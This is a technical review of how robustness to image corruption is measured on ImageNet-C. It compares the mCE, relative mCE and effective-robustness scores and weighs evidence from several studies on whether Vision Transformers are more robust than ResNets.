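VGG-19 makes fewer mistakes than ResNet-18 on clean photographs (27.6% against 30.2%), but its mCE is worse (88.9 against 84.7). The table shows that VGG-19 is slightly better on fog and brightness and worse on the other 13 types. Pixelation alone accounts for a third of the total gap, and pixelation and JPEG compression together account for 47%. VGG-19 mislabels about 73% of the pixelated images, and ResNet-18 mislabels about 57%.

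Leaving out pixelation and JPEG compression would reduce the gap from about 4.4 points to 2.7 (calculated from the rounded CEs), so they account for only part of ResNet-18's lead. But the two networks are nearly level on weather and far apart on pixelation, so "ResNet-18 is more robust" describes them poorly.

ResNet-18 has BN layers and the plain VGG-19 has none, so ResNet-18's lead shouldn't be credited to its shortcuts either. With BN, VGG-19's mCE falls to 81.6, which is better than ResNet-18's, and it beats ResNet-18 on 12 of the 15 corruption types, all except glass blur, elastic transformation and pixelation. The normalisation layer thus changes the order of these two architectures, and ResNets and ViTs usually differ in their normalisation layers too.

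DenseNet-121 is a clearer example of corruption results differing from clean results. Its clean error is worse than ResNet-50's (25.6% against 23.9%), but its mCE is better (73.4 against 76.7), as is its relative mCE (92.8 against 105.0). Better general accuracy therefore cannot explain its lead. Clean error also does not reliably predict the size of such differences. VGG-19 with BN has almost the same clean error as DenseNet-121 (25.8%), but its mCE is 8.2 points higher.

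Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that the way DenseNets combine features from many layers makes them more robust. The comparison with ResNet-50 is consistent with this, but it does not isolate the cause because the networks also differ in other ways.

### Related distortions get several votes

Three of the 15 corruption types are noise and four are blur. Gaussian, shot and impulse noise all scatter random errors over individual pixels, so a network that handles one well tends to handle the others well. For each of the six networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich compare with AlexNet, the three noise CEs lie within six points of one another, and the CEs for defocus, motion and zoom blur lie within five. Glass blur behaves differently, plausibly because it also swaps pixels. The four digital distortions have much less in common, and VGG-19's CEs for them range from 80 to 102.

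An improvement that works on all three noise types counts three times in mCE. Cutting the error on each noise type by 10 percentage points lowers mCE by 2.2 points. The same cut lowers mCE by 3.3 points when made on all four blurs, but by only 0.8 when made on fog alone. DenseNet-121's 3.3-point mCE lead over ResNet-50 could in principle come from noise alone, if its error were about 15 percentage points lower on each noise type. Hendrycks and Dietterich find that DenseNets resist noise better than ResNets, as do Multigrid networks, which process an image at several scales at once and have an mCE of 73.3.

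Resistance to noise is not enough if accuracy falls on other images. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried removing noise from images before passing them to ResNet-50, using a program that estimated how much noise each image contained. The mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They attribute this to the program also smoothing away fine detail in images without noise, which cancelled the gains on noisy ones. Averaging over varied corruptions can reveal this problem, even though three of them are types of noise.

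Averaging first within the benchmark's four groups would not remove the duplication. It would raise the weight of noise, the smallest group, from 20% in an equal average over types to 25%. Another option is to count all noise as one type and all blur as one type, and keep the eight remaining types separate. ResNet-18 then beats VGG-19 by 4.8 points, slightly more than before, so that ranking does not depend on the duplicates. The choice could matter much more for a network that is strong mainly on noise or blur. The benchmark's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, recommend checking results on all 15 types, because some methods are exceptional against noise and others help on some corruptions and hurt on others.

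### Objections to relative mCE

A model that is very accurate on clean images can be much less accurate on corrupted ones and still have a good mCE. Relative mCE measures this drop, but it has other problems.

The most serious problem with relative mCE is that a model can score well because its clean error is already high. A classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same label has an error of 99.9% on the clean images and on every corrupted set. Its error never rises, so its relative mCE is 0, far better than that of any real network here.

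Real networks show a milder form of the same effect. ResNet-50 has a lower error than ResNet-18 on clean images and on all 15 corruption types. Yet ResNet-50 has the worse relative mCE, at 105.0 compared with 103.9 for ResNet-18. AlexNet, the least accurate network in the comparison, has a better score than either, at 100.

This is partly because a weak model has less accuracy to lose. AlexNet's clean accuracy is 56.5%, so its error can rise by at most 56.5 points, and impulse noise raises it by 48.8. ResNet-50's error can rise by up to 76.1 points.

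One of Hendrycks and Dietterich's main conclusions, inferred from relative mCE, was that robustness "in itself" had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. This is right if the loss of accuracy is measured in percentage points. Averaged over all corruption types and severities, AlexNet loses about 35 points, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 each lose about 37. The networks differ considerably when the loss is measured as a share of clean accuracy. AlexNet keeps about 37% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, ResNet-18 keeps 47% and ResNet-50 keeps 51%. Neither measure is obviously the correct one, so the claim of no progress depends partly on which is used.

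Relative mCE also has more uneven weights than mCE. It divides by AlexNet's increases in error, which are 13 points for brightness and 17 for JPEG compression, but 49 for impulse noise. A percentage point on brightness therefore counts almost four times as much as one on impulse noise. Brightness, JPEG compression and elastic transformation together make up 37% of the total weight. SqueezeNet, a very compact convolutional network, has a relative CE of 229 for JPEG compression. If that value were 100, the network's relative mCE would be 109.3 instead of 117.9.

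These objections are weaker when the models have similar clean errors. DenseNet-121's clean error is only 1.7 points above ResNet-50's, but its relative mCE is 12.2 points lower, which is too large a difference to attribute to the higher clean error. ResNeXt-50's clean error (22.9%) is lower than ResNet-50's, and its relative mCE (88.6) is also much lower, so a higher clean error can't explain its result.

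### Effective robustness

A different approach is to ask how accurate a model is on corrupted images compared with other models of the same clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this effective robustness and define it as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the altered one. The function β gives the accuracy on the altered set expected of a standard model with the same clean accuracy. A positive ρ means the model does better than expected.

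In one example, a model's accuracy falls from 80% on clean images to 75% on altered ones, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both test sets. But suppose standard models with 80% clean accuracy typically reach 70% on the altered set, and those with 90% reach 82%. The first model's effective robustness is then +5 points, and the second's is −6.

Taori and colleagues estimate β by fitting a straight line to the accuracies of 78 models trained on ImageNet without special measures for robustness. They first convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is as large as a rise from 90% to about 93%. This suits accuracies because the last few mistakes are usually the hardest to remove.

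The classifier that always gives the same label has an effective robustness of at most 0.1 points, because it is right on 0.1% of the images and β cannot be negative.

A rough version of the method works with the published mCEs. A line through ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 rises by 1.27 mCE points for each point of clean error and predicts an mCE of 78.9 at DenseNet-121's clean error. DenseNet-121's actual mCE is 73.4, which is 5.5 points better. On the public list of ResNet-50 results that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, a network trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, has an mCE of 53.6. Its clean error is 24.2%, slightly worse than the baseline's 23.85%, so clean accuracy explains none of its gain. By contrast, Assemble-ResNet50, which combines several techniques, has an mCE of 56.5 and a clean error of 17.9%. If the line holds at that clean error, better clean accuracy accounts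 for between 7 and 8 of its 20 points of improvement. These estimates are uncertain because the line is based on only two networks and may bend outside their range.

The result depends heavily on the reference models. ResNet-50 lies exactly on the line through the two ResNets because it is one of them. A line through VGG-11 and VGG-19 without BN predicts an mCE of 83.9 at ResNet-50's clean error, which makes ResNet-50 7.2 points better than expected. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that the expected accuracy may depend on architecture as well as on clean accuracy. Their standard models range from AlexNet to EfficientNet, both convolutional. A ViT's effective robustness on such a baseline would be its advantage over the convolutional trend, including any effects of differences in training data and recipe.

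A positive ρ does not make a method useful either, because a training method could raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues found this in models trained to resist adversarial attacks. On a test with neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the corresponding models without that training. The researchers call this difference in accuracy relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the model with the method and f is the same model without it. Despite its name, relative robustness is unrelated to relative mCE, because it does not involve clean accuracy. They say a useful method should have both a positive ρ and a positive τ.

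### Choosing a score

Someone choosing a model to deploy most needs to know how accurate it will be on damaged images, and the all-severity average is the easiest figure to interpret for this purpose. ResNet-50's 39% is the share of images it would label correctly if all corruption types and severities were equally common. They rarely are, so for a camera used mostly in fog, the error rates for fog are more informative than any average. This is especially relevant when comparing ResNets and ViTs, since their strengths can lie in different corruption types.

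mCE is useful mainly because so many published results use it. It ranks models by accuracy on corrupted images, with extra weight on the types AlexNet found easy, and a small difference in mCE may disappear under equal weights. The severity-5 average answers a narrower question about heavy corruption. It suits adaptation experiments, though a respectable average can hide a corruption type on which the adapting model has collapsed.

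Relative mCE measures how much corruption raises a model's error. It works reasonably well for comparing models with similar clean errors, and it should always appear next to those errors. When clean accuracies differ, as they often do between a ResNet and a ViT, effective robustness better shows whether one model is more accurate on corrupted images than its clean accuracy predicts.

A reader who has the 75 error rates, the clean error and AlexNet's errors can compute all of these scores except effective robustness, which also requires results for a set of reference models on the same files. A reader who has only one published summary score cannot compute the others from it.

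## Unadapted ResNets and Vision Transformers compared

Whether a ViT outperforms a ResNet on ImageNet-C, and by how much, depends on what the comparison holds fixed. By 2022, most researchers who had compared the two kinds of network had concluded that Transformers cope better with altered images than convolutional networks do. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) call this almost unanimous conclusion mostly misleading.

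### Released checkpoints

The early studies mostly ran public checkpoints on the same images. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared ViTs with ResNet baselines on a range of robustness tests. *Vision Transformers Are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2022) used six ImageNet-based test sets to compare ViTs with Big Transfer (BiT) models, ResNet variants designed for large-scale pretraining, and concluded that ViTs are more robust. *Robustifying Vision Transformer without Retraining from Scratch by Test-Time Class-Conditional Feature Alignment* (Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa, 2022) cites such work as evidence that ViTs are inherently more robust.

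Such comparisons don't show that either architecture is inherently more robust. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) object that researchers usually compare a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with a ViT-Base, which has about 86 million, and that the two also differ in training data, training length and augmentation. Pinto and colleagues mention a study in which the Transformers were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000-class ImageNet comes, while the convolutional networks were trained only on the 1,000-class version.

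Pretraining data alone can have a large effect. Pinto and colleagues tested ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. Pretraining raised its clean accuracy only from 83.7% to 85.5%. Accuracy rose more on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because ResNets misclassified them (from 35.8% to 52.6%), and on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes (from 51.7% to 62.5%). Neither set contains synthetic corruptions, but a ViT with this pretraining clearly has an advantage unrelated to attention over a ResNet without it.

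The training recipe affects results on ImageNet-C itself. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists an mCE of 76.7 for a ResNet-50 trained with the old recipe and 66.5 for one trained with a modern recipe, which also raises clean accuracy from 75.7% to 80.7%. If the rough line through ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 holds here (1.27 mCE points per point of clean error), better clean accuracy accounts for about 6 of the 10 points by which mCE falls. The rest would be a gain specific to corrupted images. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, lowers the mCE to 71.7 on its own while adding only one point of clean accuracy.

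### Each family with its own recipe

Pinto and colleagues held the pretraining data and the test procedure fixed but kept the training recipe that each model's designers chose. They reasoned that someone choosing a model wants to know how well each family does at its best, and that forcing a common recipe on both can make one of them perform worse. The convolutional models were BiT and ConvNeXt, and the Transformers were ViT and Swin. Swin Transformers compute attention within small windows and, like ResNets, shrink their feature maps in stages.

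Neither convolutional networks nor transformers were more robust overall. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, each with about 195 million parameters, scored within 1.3 points of each other on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) and ImageNet-Sketch, and Swin-L was ahead only on ImageNet-A. ViT-B/16 was far behind both, with 24.2% on ImageNet-A against 58.2% for ConvNeXt-L and 59.5% for Swin-L. Comparing only ViT-B/16 with ConvNeXt-L would have suggested that convolution is the more robust design, while comparing only Swin-L with a BiT model would have suggested the opposite. The tests did not include ImageNet-C, so the similarity between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L may not extend to noise, blur or fog.

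Input preprocessing can also change the comparison considerably. For the main results, Pinto and colleagues gave every model the usual 224-pixel centre crop. When they switched to the settings that the timm library recommends for each model, the smallest BiT ResNet's accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.1% on clean images and from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A. ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-A barely changed, from 24.2% to 23.3%. The ViT's ImageNet-A accuracy was therefore more than twice the ResNet's with the centre crop, but slightly lower than the ResNet's with the timm settings.

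This makes some earlier results harder to interpret. Paul and Chen highlight a ViT with 28.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A, 4.3 times that of its convolutional counterpart, which implies about 6.5% for the convolutional model. Preprocessing could account for part of that gap. Pinto's group preferred the common procedure because choosing the settings separately for each model risks fitting them to the test set.

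### One light recipe for 49 architectures

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) instead held the training recipe fixed, except for the optimiser. They trained 49 architectures for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) with light augmentation: random crops, mirroring and colour changes. They optimised the convolutional networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the Transformers with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, because Transformers fail to train properly with SGD.

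At comparable sizes, the convolutional networks were more robust than the transformers to the study's natural noise category, which includes ImageNet-C, and to system noise, meaning differences in the software that decodes and resizes images. The transformers were more robust only to adversarial attacks. The five best architectures on ImageNet-C were all convolutional, with ResNeXt-101 first. Three of these five were also among the five most accurate on clean images, so general accuracy probably explains part of the ranking.

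Tang and colleagues call their ImageNet-C score "1 − mCE". ResNet-50 scored 41.4, which would mean an mCE of 58.6, far better than the usual 76.7 for a network with about the same clean accuracy. The score fits much better as plain accuracy averaged over all severities, which was about 39% for Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50, so the scores below are treated as average accuracies.

With the light recipe, ViT-B/16 trailed ResNet-50 by almost 10 points on clean images (66.7% against 76.3%) and by 11.4 points on ImageNet-C (30.0% against 41.4%). Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the ViT's ImageNet-C accuracy to 40.5%. A full recipe designed for Transformers raised it to 41.5%, level with ResNet-50, and raised clean accuracy to 75.1%.

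Pretraining on ImageNet-21K turned ResNet-50's 11-point lead on ImageNet-C into a 7.5-point lead for ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 rose to 50.2%, while ResNet-50 gained little and reached 42.7%.

### ResNet-50 against DeiT-S

Bai and colleagues also aligned training, but they chose two models that match in size and clean accuracy as well. Their Transformer was DeiT-S (short for "data-efficient image Transformer"), a small ViT with about 22 million parameters and a training recipe that needs no extra pretraining data. The recipe uses AdamW, a smoothly falling learning rate and three strong augmentations: Mixup; CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another; and RandAugment, which applies random image operations. (Some of these operations resemble benchmark corruptions, and the next section discusses this overlap.) After 100 epochs, DeiT-S reached 76.8% clean accuracy and a ResNet-50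 with its own standard recipe reached 76.9%.

DeiT-S had an ImageNet-C error of 48.0 and ResNet-50 an error of 57.9. The paper labels these values mCE, but they are too low for that and are close to the plain averages from Tang's group. The instructions for the study's code, mirrored on ecosyste.ms, also describe the ImageNet-C result as an error rate calculated over the noise, blur, weather and digital categories. The 57.9 therefore can't be compared with the mCE of 66.5 for a modern ResNet-50.

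Training ResNet-50 with the DeiT recipe reduced its error only to 55.6. When Bai and colleagues changed one element of the recipe at a time, the smoother learning-rate schedule lowered the error from 57.9 to 56.9, but replacing SGD with AdamW then raised it to 59.3. Keeping SGD and adding RandAugment and Mixup gave the best result, 52.3. Adding CutMix as well raised the error to 54.0.

The researchers concluded from these experiments that differences in recipe are not the key to the gap, but their results support a weaker claim. The best recipe removed 5.6 of the original 9.9 points, more than half. The remaining 4.3 points are still substantial, and poor tuning of the ResNet does not explain them, because the researchers chose its recipe by its results on the robustness tests and did not tune DeiT-S in the same way. ResNet-50 did lose some clean accuracy under this recipe, falling to 75.7%.

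Longer training did not close the gap. After 300 epochs, the usual length for DeiT, the error was 42.8 for DeiT-S and 50.3 for ResNet-50, but DeiT-S was now 1.8 points more accurate on clean images. Bai and colleagues considered that comparison unfair and added larger ResNets to match clean accuracy. ResNet-101, with twice the parameters of DeiT-S, had an error of 45.8. The larger DeiT-B had an error of 38.0, compared with 40.8 for ResNet-200. At equal clean accuracy, the Transformers' error was therefore about 3 points lower.

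They also tried knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. A ResNet-50 student with a DeiT-S teacher still had an error of 54.2, while a DeiT-S student with a ResNet-50 teacher had an error of 49.3, much lower than its teacher's 55.6. Robustness evidently depended on the student's architecture. This rules out an explanation based on the training targets, but it doesn't identify which part of the architecture is responsible.

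### Why the two aligned studies disagree

Tang's group and Bai's group each aligned the training of ResNets and Transformers, but they used different recipes and reached opposite conclusions about robustness to corruption. Tang's group used a recipe close to ordinary ResNet training, under which a ViT overfits because it has few built-in assumptions about images. Bai's group used the strong augmentation that a ViT needs, and said that DeiT-S would be significantly less accurate without it.

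The table puts the results on one scale, the average error on ImageNet-C. The values for Tang's group are 100 minus the published score.

| Study and training | ResNet-50: clean accuracy | ResNet-50: ImageNet-C error | Transformer | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, light recipe for both | 76.3 | 58.6 | ViT-B/16 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Tang and colleagues, Transformer recipe for the ViT only | 76.3 | 58.6 | ViT-B/16 | 75.1 | 58.5 |
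| Bai and colleagues, each with its own recipe | 76.9 | 57.9 | DeiT-S | 76.8 | 48.0 |
| Bai and colleagues, DeiT recipe for both | 76.3 | 55.6 | DeiT-S | 76.8 | 48.0 |
| Bai and colleagues, best recipe found for ResNet-50 | 75.7 | 52.3 | DeiT-S | 76.8 | 48.0 |
| Bai and colleagues, DeiT recipe for both, 300 epochs | 78.1 | 50.3 | DeiT-S | 79.9 | 42.8 |

Both studies can be right, because the ranking depends on training as well as architecture. A ResNet is more robust with light augmentation and no extra data, but the Transformer leads when augmentation is strong enough to train it well.

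ViT-B/16 trained with a Transformer recipe in Tang's study has a clean accuracy within two points of Bai's DeiT-S, but its error on corrupted images is more than 10 points higher. This gap is as large as the original one between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. The image files and the scoring are unlikely to be the cause, because the two studies' ResNet-50 results with standard training differ by only 0.7 points. Some difference in how the two groups trained their Transformers probably has a large effect on corruption error and very little on clean accuracy.

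### ViT components in a ResNet

A ViT differs from a ResNet in more than attention. It also cuts the image into large patches at the start, combines information over long distances, and has fewer normalisation layers and activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers). In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) gave ResNets these properties without adding attention. Two of the researchers had worked on the DeiT-S comparison and now argued against its conclusion.

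They trained all the models of this size with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe and kept computation close to DeiT-S's. ResNet-50 had an ImageNet-C error of 51.2 and DeiT-S had 42.8. They then built four ResNets around depth-wise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, so large filters need less computation. In the "inverted" versions, each block widens its channels fourfold in the middle instead of narrowing them. The "up" and "down" versions move the depth-wise convolution earlier or later in the block. These ResNets matched DeiT-S's clean accuracy, but their ImageNet-C errors were still between 47.7 and 50.1.

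A standard ResNet begins with overlapping 7 × 7 filters and a pooling step. Wang's group next replaced these with the non-overlapping patches of a ViT. Patches of 4 × 4 pixels made three of the four networks slightly worse. Patches of 16 × 16, the size in ViT-B/16, lowered the error of every network by 4 to 6 points, although clean accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points. Using a stack of small convolutions instead gave better results on clean images but helped much less with corruption, and made one network worse.

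Larger filters imitate attention's ability to connect distant parts of an image. Errors generally fell as the filters grew from 3 × 3, then levelled off at the largest sizes. Finally, the researchers kept only one of the three normalisation layers and one of the three activations in each block. In the "up" version, keeping layers in good positions reduced the error from 47.9 to 45.0, whereas keeping the wrong activation raised it to 65.0.

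The table shows the ImageNet-C error as these changes accumulate. The larger filters are 11 × 11, except in the plain inverted network, where they are 7 × 7 because training became unstable with bigger ones.

| Network | Starting version | 16 × 16 patches | Patches and larger filters | All three changes | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-wise | 50.1 | 44.3 | 42.5 | 42.3 | 79.4 |
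| Inverted | 47.7 | 42.5 | 41.1 | 42.1 | 79.0 |
| Inverted, "up" | 47.9 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 40.9 | 79.2 |
| Inverted, "down" | 49.0 | 43.8 | 43.7 | 41.6 | 79.9 |
| DeiT-S, for comparison | | | | 42.8 | 79.8 |

The patches account for most of the improvement in all four networks. The effects of the other two changes vary more between networks. Once the patches are in place, larger filters improve the first two networks by more than a point but barely help the last two. Removing layers improves the last two by 2 to 3 points but makes the inverted network worse.

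All four final networks have a lower error than DeiT-S, but the margins of 0.5 to 1.9 points are too small to show that convolution is better. Wang and colleagues chose filter sizes and layer positions by their results on the same benchmarks, which favours their networks. Repeated runs of their own models varied little, but their ResNet-50 differs by 0.9 points from the one Bai's group trained for the same number of epochs with the DeiT recipe. It is fair to call the four networks as robust as DeiT-S, so a network can reach this level of robustness without attention. Layer normalisation isn't necessary either, since the normalisation layers left in these ResNets are batch normalisation.

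At a larger scale, three of the four modified ResNets had errors of 35.1 to 35.6, compared with 37.9 for DeiT-B and 38.8 for the fourth ResNet. This is weaker evidence about architecture because the larger ResNets used the ConvNeXt recipe.

### Differences between corruption types

Averages do not show which images the ViT does better on. Kojima and colleagues tested several backbones on severity-5 images in the same pipeline. Their ViT-B/16 is an "AugReg" checkpoint, which was improved by data augmentation during pretraining. The table gives the unadapted models' errors on four corruption types and the corresponding accuracies.

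| Corruption type | ResNet-50 error | ViT-B/16 error | Difference | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 97.8 | 53.1 | 44.7 | 2.2 | 46.9 |
| Glass blur | 90.2 | 65.8 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 34.2 |
| Zoom blur | 77.5 | 55.3 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 44.7 |
| Snow | 83.1 | 43.1 | 40.0 | 16.9 | 56.9 |

The ViT is far more accurate than ResNet-50 on all four corruption types, and its largest lead is twice its smallest. Under heavy Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 labels very few images correctly, while the ViT still gets almost half right. The ViT's lead is almost as large on snow and much smaller on the two blurs.

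These differences are much larger than the 3 to 10 points in Bai's study, though the figures aren't directly comparable because severity 5 is harsher than the average over all severities. The models also differ in size, pretraining and augmentation. The table can help someone choose between these two checkpoints, but it measures the combined effect of all the differences between them.

For the same reason, results on a single corruption type can mislead. The ViT leads by about 45 points on noise but by half that on zoom blur. Published baselines for the "same" ViT also conflict, which a later section examines.

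### The frequency account

One proposed explanation for such patterns is based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies are gradual changes of brightness, such as the shading of a wall, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as edges and texture. Most of the energy in a photograph is at low frequencies. Independent pixel noise has equal energy at all frequencies on average, so as the noise increases, it obscures fine detail long before broad shapes.

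Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, applied this idea to convolutional networks. They found that training with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples made networks more robust to corruptions concentrated at high frequencies, but less robust to low-frequency corruptions such as fog and reduced contrast. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, extended the idea to compare self-attention with convolutions. They argue that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter, reducing high frequencies, while convolutions tend to act as high-pass filters, and that ViTs are therefore less sensitive to high-frequency noise.

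A small calculation shows why attention might do this. Attention replaces the content of token i with a weighted average of the contents v of all the tokens:

output(i) = Σ over j of a(i, j) · v(j).

The weights a(i, j) are never negative and add up to 1. If independent noise with variance σ² is added to each v(j), and the weights stay the same, the noise in the output has variance

σ² · Σ over j of a(i, j)²,

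which can't exceed σ². With equal weights on 196 patches it is σ²/196, so the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of 14. A convolution can have negative weights. A simple detector of fine detail with weights −1, 2 and −1 gives 0 on an even surface and multiplies the noise variance by 6. The contrast isn't absolute, since a convolution can also learn to smooth, noise changes the attention weights themselves, and the residual connections carry unaveraged values past each attention layer.

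In its simple form, the account implies that a ViT should outperform a ResNet most on noise, which adds high frequencies, and on blur, which removes them. A network that relies on broad shapes should be less affected by both. The ViT's lead should be smaller on corruptions that alter low frequencies.

The result for Gaussian noise agrees with this, but snow does not fit as well. Much of the change snow makes, especially the overall whitening, is at low and middle frequencies, yet the ViT's lead is far larger on snow than on either blur. On the logit scale used for effective robustness, the lead on noise is now well above the rest, but the lead on snow is still larger than on the blurs. The differences are 3.7 for Gaussian noise, 1.9 for snow, 1.6 for glass blur and 1.0 for zoom blur.

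Results on fog and contrast would test the account more directly, preferably from a ResNet and a ViT trained with the same recipe. Even if they fit perfectly, they would not show that attention is the cause. In Yin's experiments, training alone changed which frequencies a network could tolerate, and the augmentation used to train the AugReg checkpoint might do the same. Large patches might also have this effect, because the patch layer can learn filters that average over 16 × 16 pixels.

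### Attention, recipe and data

The best evidence that something about Transformers improves robustness is that they still lead ResNets in matched comparisons. Bai's group measured a lead of 4.3 points over ResNet-50 trained with the best recipe they found, and about 3 points over larger ResNets with the same clean accuracy. Distillation did not transfer the lead to ResNets. The group attributes it to "self-attention-like architectures", and to support this they built a hybrid network that feeds the output of a ResNet-18 stage into a small DeiT. The hybrid was more robust than ResNet-50, but the gains they quote are 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on a set of images with altered textures, not on ImageNet-C.

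Attention was only one of the differences between the matched models. DeiT-S also has large patches, layer normalisation and a smoother activation function called GELU. The same study shows that a Transformer's advantage need not come from attention. Under adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 40.3% accuracy against a strong attack, while ResNet-50 kept 32.3%. Replacing the ResNet's activation function with GELU raised its accuracy to the same 40.3%.

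Pinto and colleagues tested the common argument that attention should learn more reliable features because it can take in the whole image. They made each image by joining a handwritten digit and a small photograph, either of which was enough to identify the class. After training, they randomised one half at a time. Accuracy stayed above 95% for every model when the photograph was random, but fell to about 50%, which is chance level, when the digit was random. ViTs and Swin Transformers relied on the digit, the simpler half, just as the convolutional networks did. The result is weak evidence about noise or blur, but it counts against the idea that a global view is enough to make a network use all the evidence in an image.

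The modified ResNets of Wang and colleagues are the strongest evidence that robustness doesn't require attention, but they don't show that attention contributes nothing inside a ViT. Their larger filters were meant to imitate attention's reach, so mixing information across wide areas of the image could help both designs, with attention as one way to do it.

Training recipe and data explain more of the gap in the usual comparison, between a standard ResNet-50 and a heavily pretrained ViT-B/16. Changing the recipe removed more than half of the difference between DeiT-S and ResNet-50. In Tang's study, ImageNet-21K pretraining added 20 points to the ViT and about 1 to the ResNet. Part of the ViT's gain only made up for the light training recipe, since the Transformer recipe added more than 11 points without extra data. The benefit of data and augmentation therefore depends on the architecture,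 so the gap cannot be divided into fixed shares for each factor.

MLP-Mixer allows a more direct test of attention because it keeps most of the ViT design but replaces attention. It splits the image into patches as a ViT does, then mixes information between them with fully connected layers whose weights don't depend on the image. Under the light recipe of Tang and colleagues, Mixer-B/16 reached 62.6% accuracy on clean images and 26.6% on ImageNet-C, compared with 66.7% and 30.0% for ViT-B/16. The ViT's lead was 4.1 points on clean images and 3.4 on corrupted ones, so this pair gives no sign that attention protects against corruption beyond making the network more accurate in general. Both networks were poorly trained, however, and the same pair trained with strong augmentation would be a better test.

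## Whether a better score means wider robustness

A network can score well on ImageNet-C because it handles corrupted images in general, or because its training images already resembled the test images. This matters when comparing ResNets and ViTs because ViT training recipes usually alter the images heavily, while older ResNet recipes do little more than crop and flip them.

### Training operations that resemble the test

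The rule against training on the test corruptions covers only exact copies of the 15 types. Augmentation recipes include a few exact copies and many similar transformations.

RandAugment, part of the DeiT recipe, usually includes changes to brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, as well as rotation, shearing and shifting. It also includes posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels, and solarising, which inverts all values above a threshold. AugMix blends several altered copies of a photograph into one, using five geometric operations and four that alter colours, but it leaves out RandAugment's brightness and contrast changes. Noise training adds random noise to the training images, and a variant called Patch Gaussian adds it only inside square patches.

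The table marks the overlap. AutoAugment is an older scheme that learned its combination of operations from data.

| Training operation | Found in | Identical test type | Similar test types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness change | RandAugment | brightness | none |
| Contrast change | RandAugment, AutoAugment | contrast | none |
| Reduced sharpness | RandAugment, AutoAugment | none | defocus blur |
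| Solarising | RandAugment, AugMix | none | impulse noise |
| Blending shifted copies | AugMix | none | motion blur |
| Gaussian noise in patches | Patch Gaussian | Gaussian noise | other noise, glass blur |

A rough calculation shows how much the identical types could affect the score. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50 mislabels about 32% of brightened images and 61% of low-contrast ones, compared with 24% of clean images. If training removed all the extra error from both types, the average error over the 15 types would fall by 3 points. That is about as large as the lead Bai and colleagues found for Transformers over ResNets of equal clean accuracy. Overlap is a less likely explanation for their 4.3-point lead for DeiT-S, because both networks in that comparison trained with RandAugment and Mixup.

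The similar types are harder to assess, because a list of operations doesn't show how much training on solarised photographs helps a model handle impulse noise.

### How resemblance lowers the error

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. In a small first experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained each network with one kind of image operation and tested it on motion blur. Networks trained on shifted, sheared or rotated images did much better than one trained on clean images, whereas posterising, equalising and solarising brought no gain. None of the training sets contained motion blur, but the training method overlays altered copies of an image, and several shifted copies overlaid look like a blur.

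To compare an augmentation with a corruption, they describe each operation t by its average effect on a trained network's features. With h(x) for the last hidden layer's output on image x,

f(t) = average over x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ].

Two operations are similar if their f values lie close together, even if they change the individual pixels differently. The minimal sample distance (MSD) between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

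MSD = min over a ∈ A of ‖ f(a) − average over c of f(c) ‖,

where A is a large random sample of the scheme's operations and c runs over samples of the corruption.

Because the measure uses the minimum distance, a single close match is enough. This reflects another of their experiments. They trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero, whereas a distance between the averages of the two distributions would have grown steadily as that share fell. A broad recipe can therefore help with a corruption that only a few of its training images resemble.

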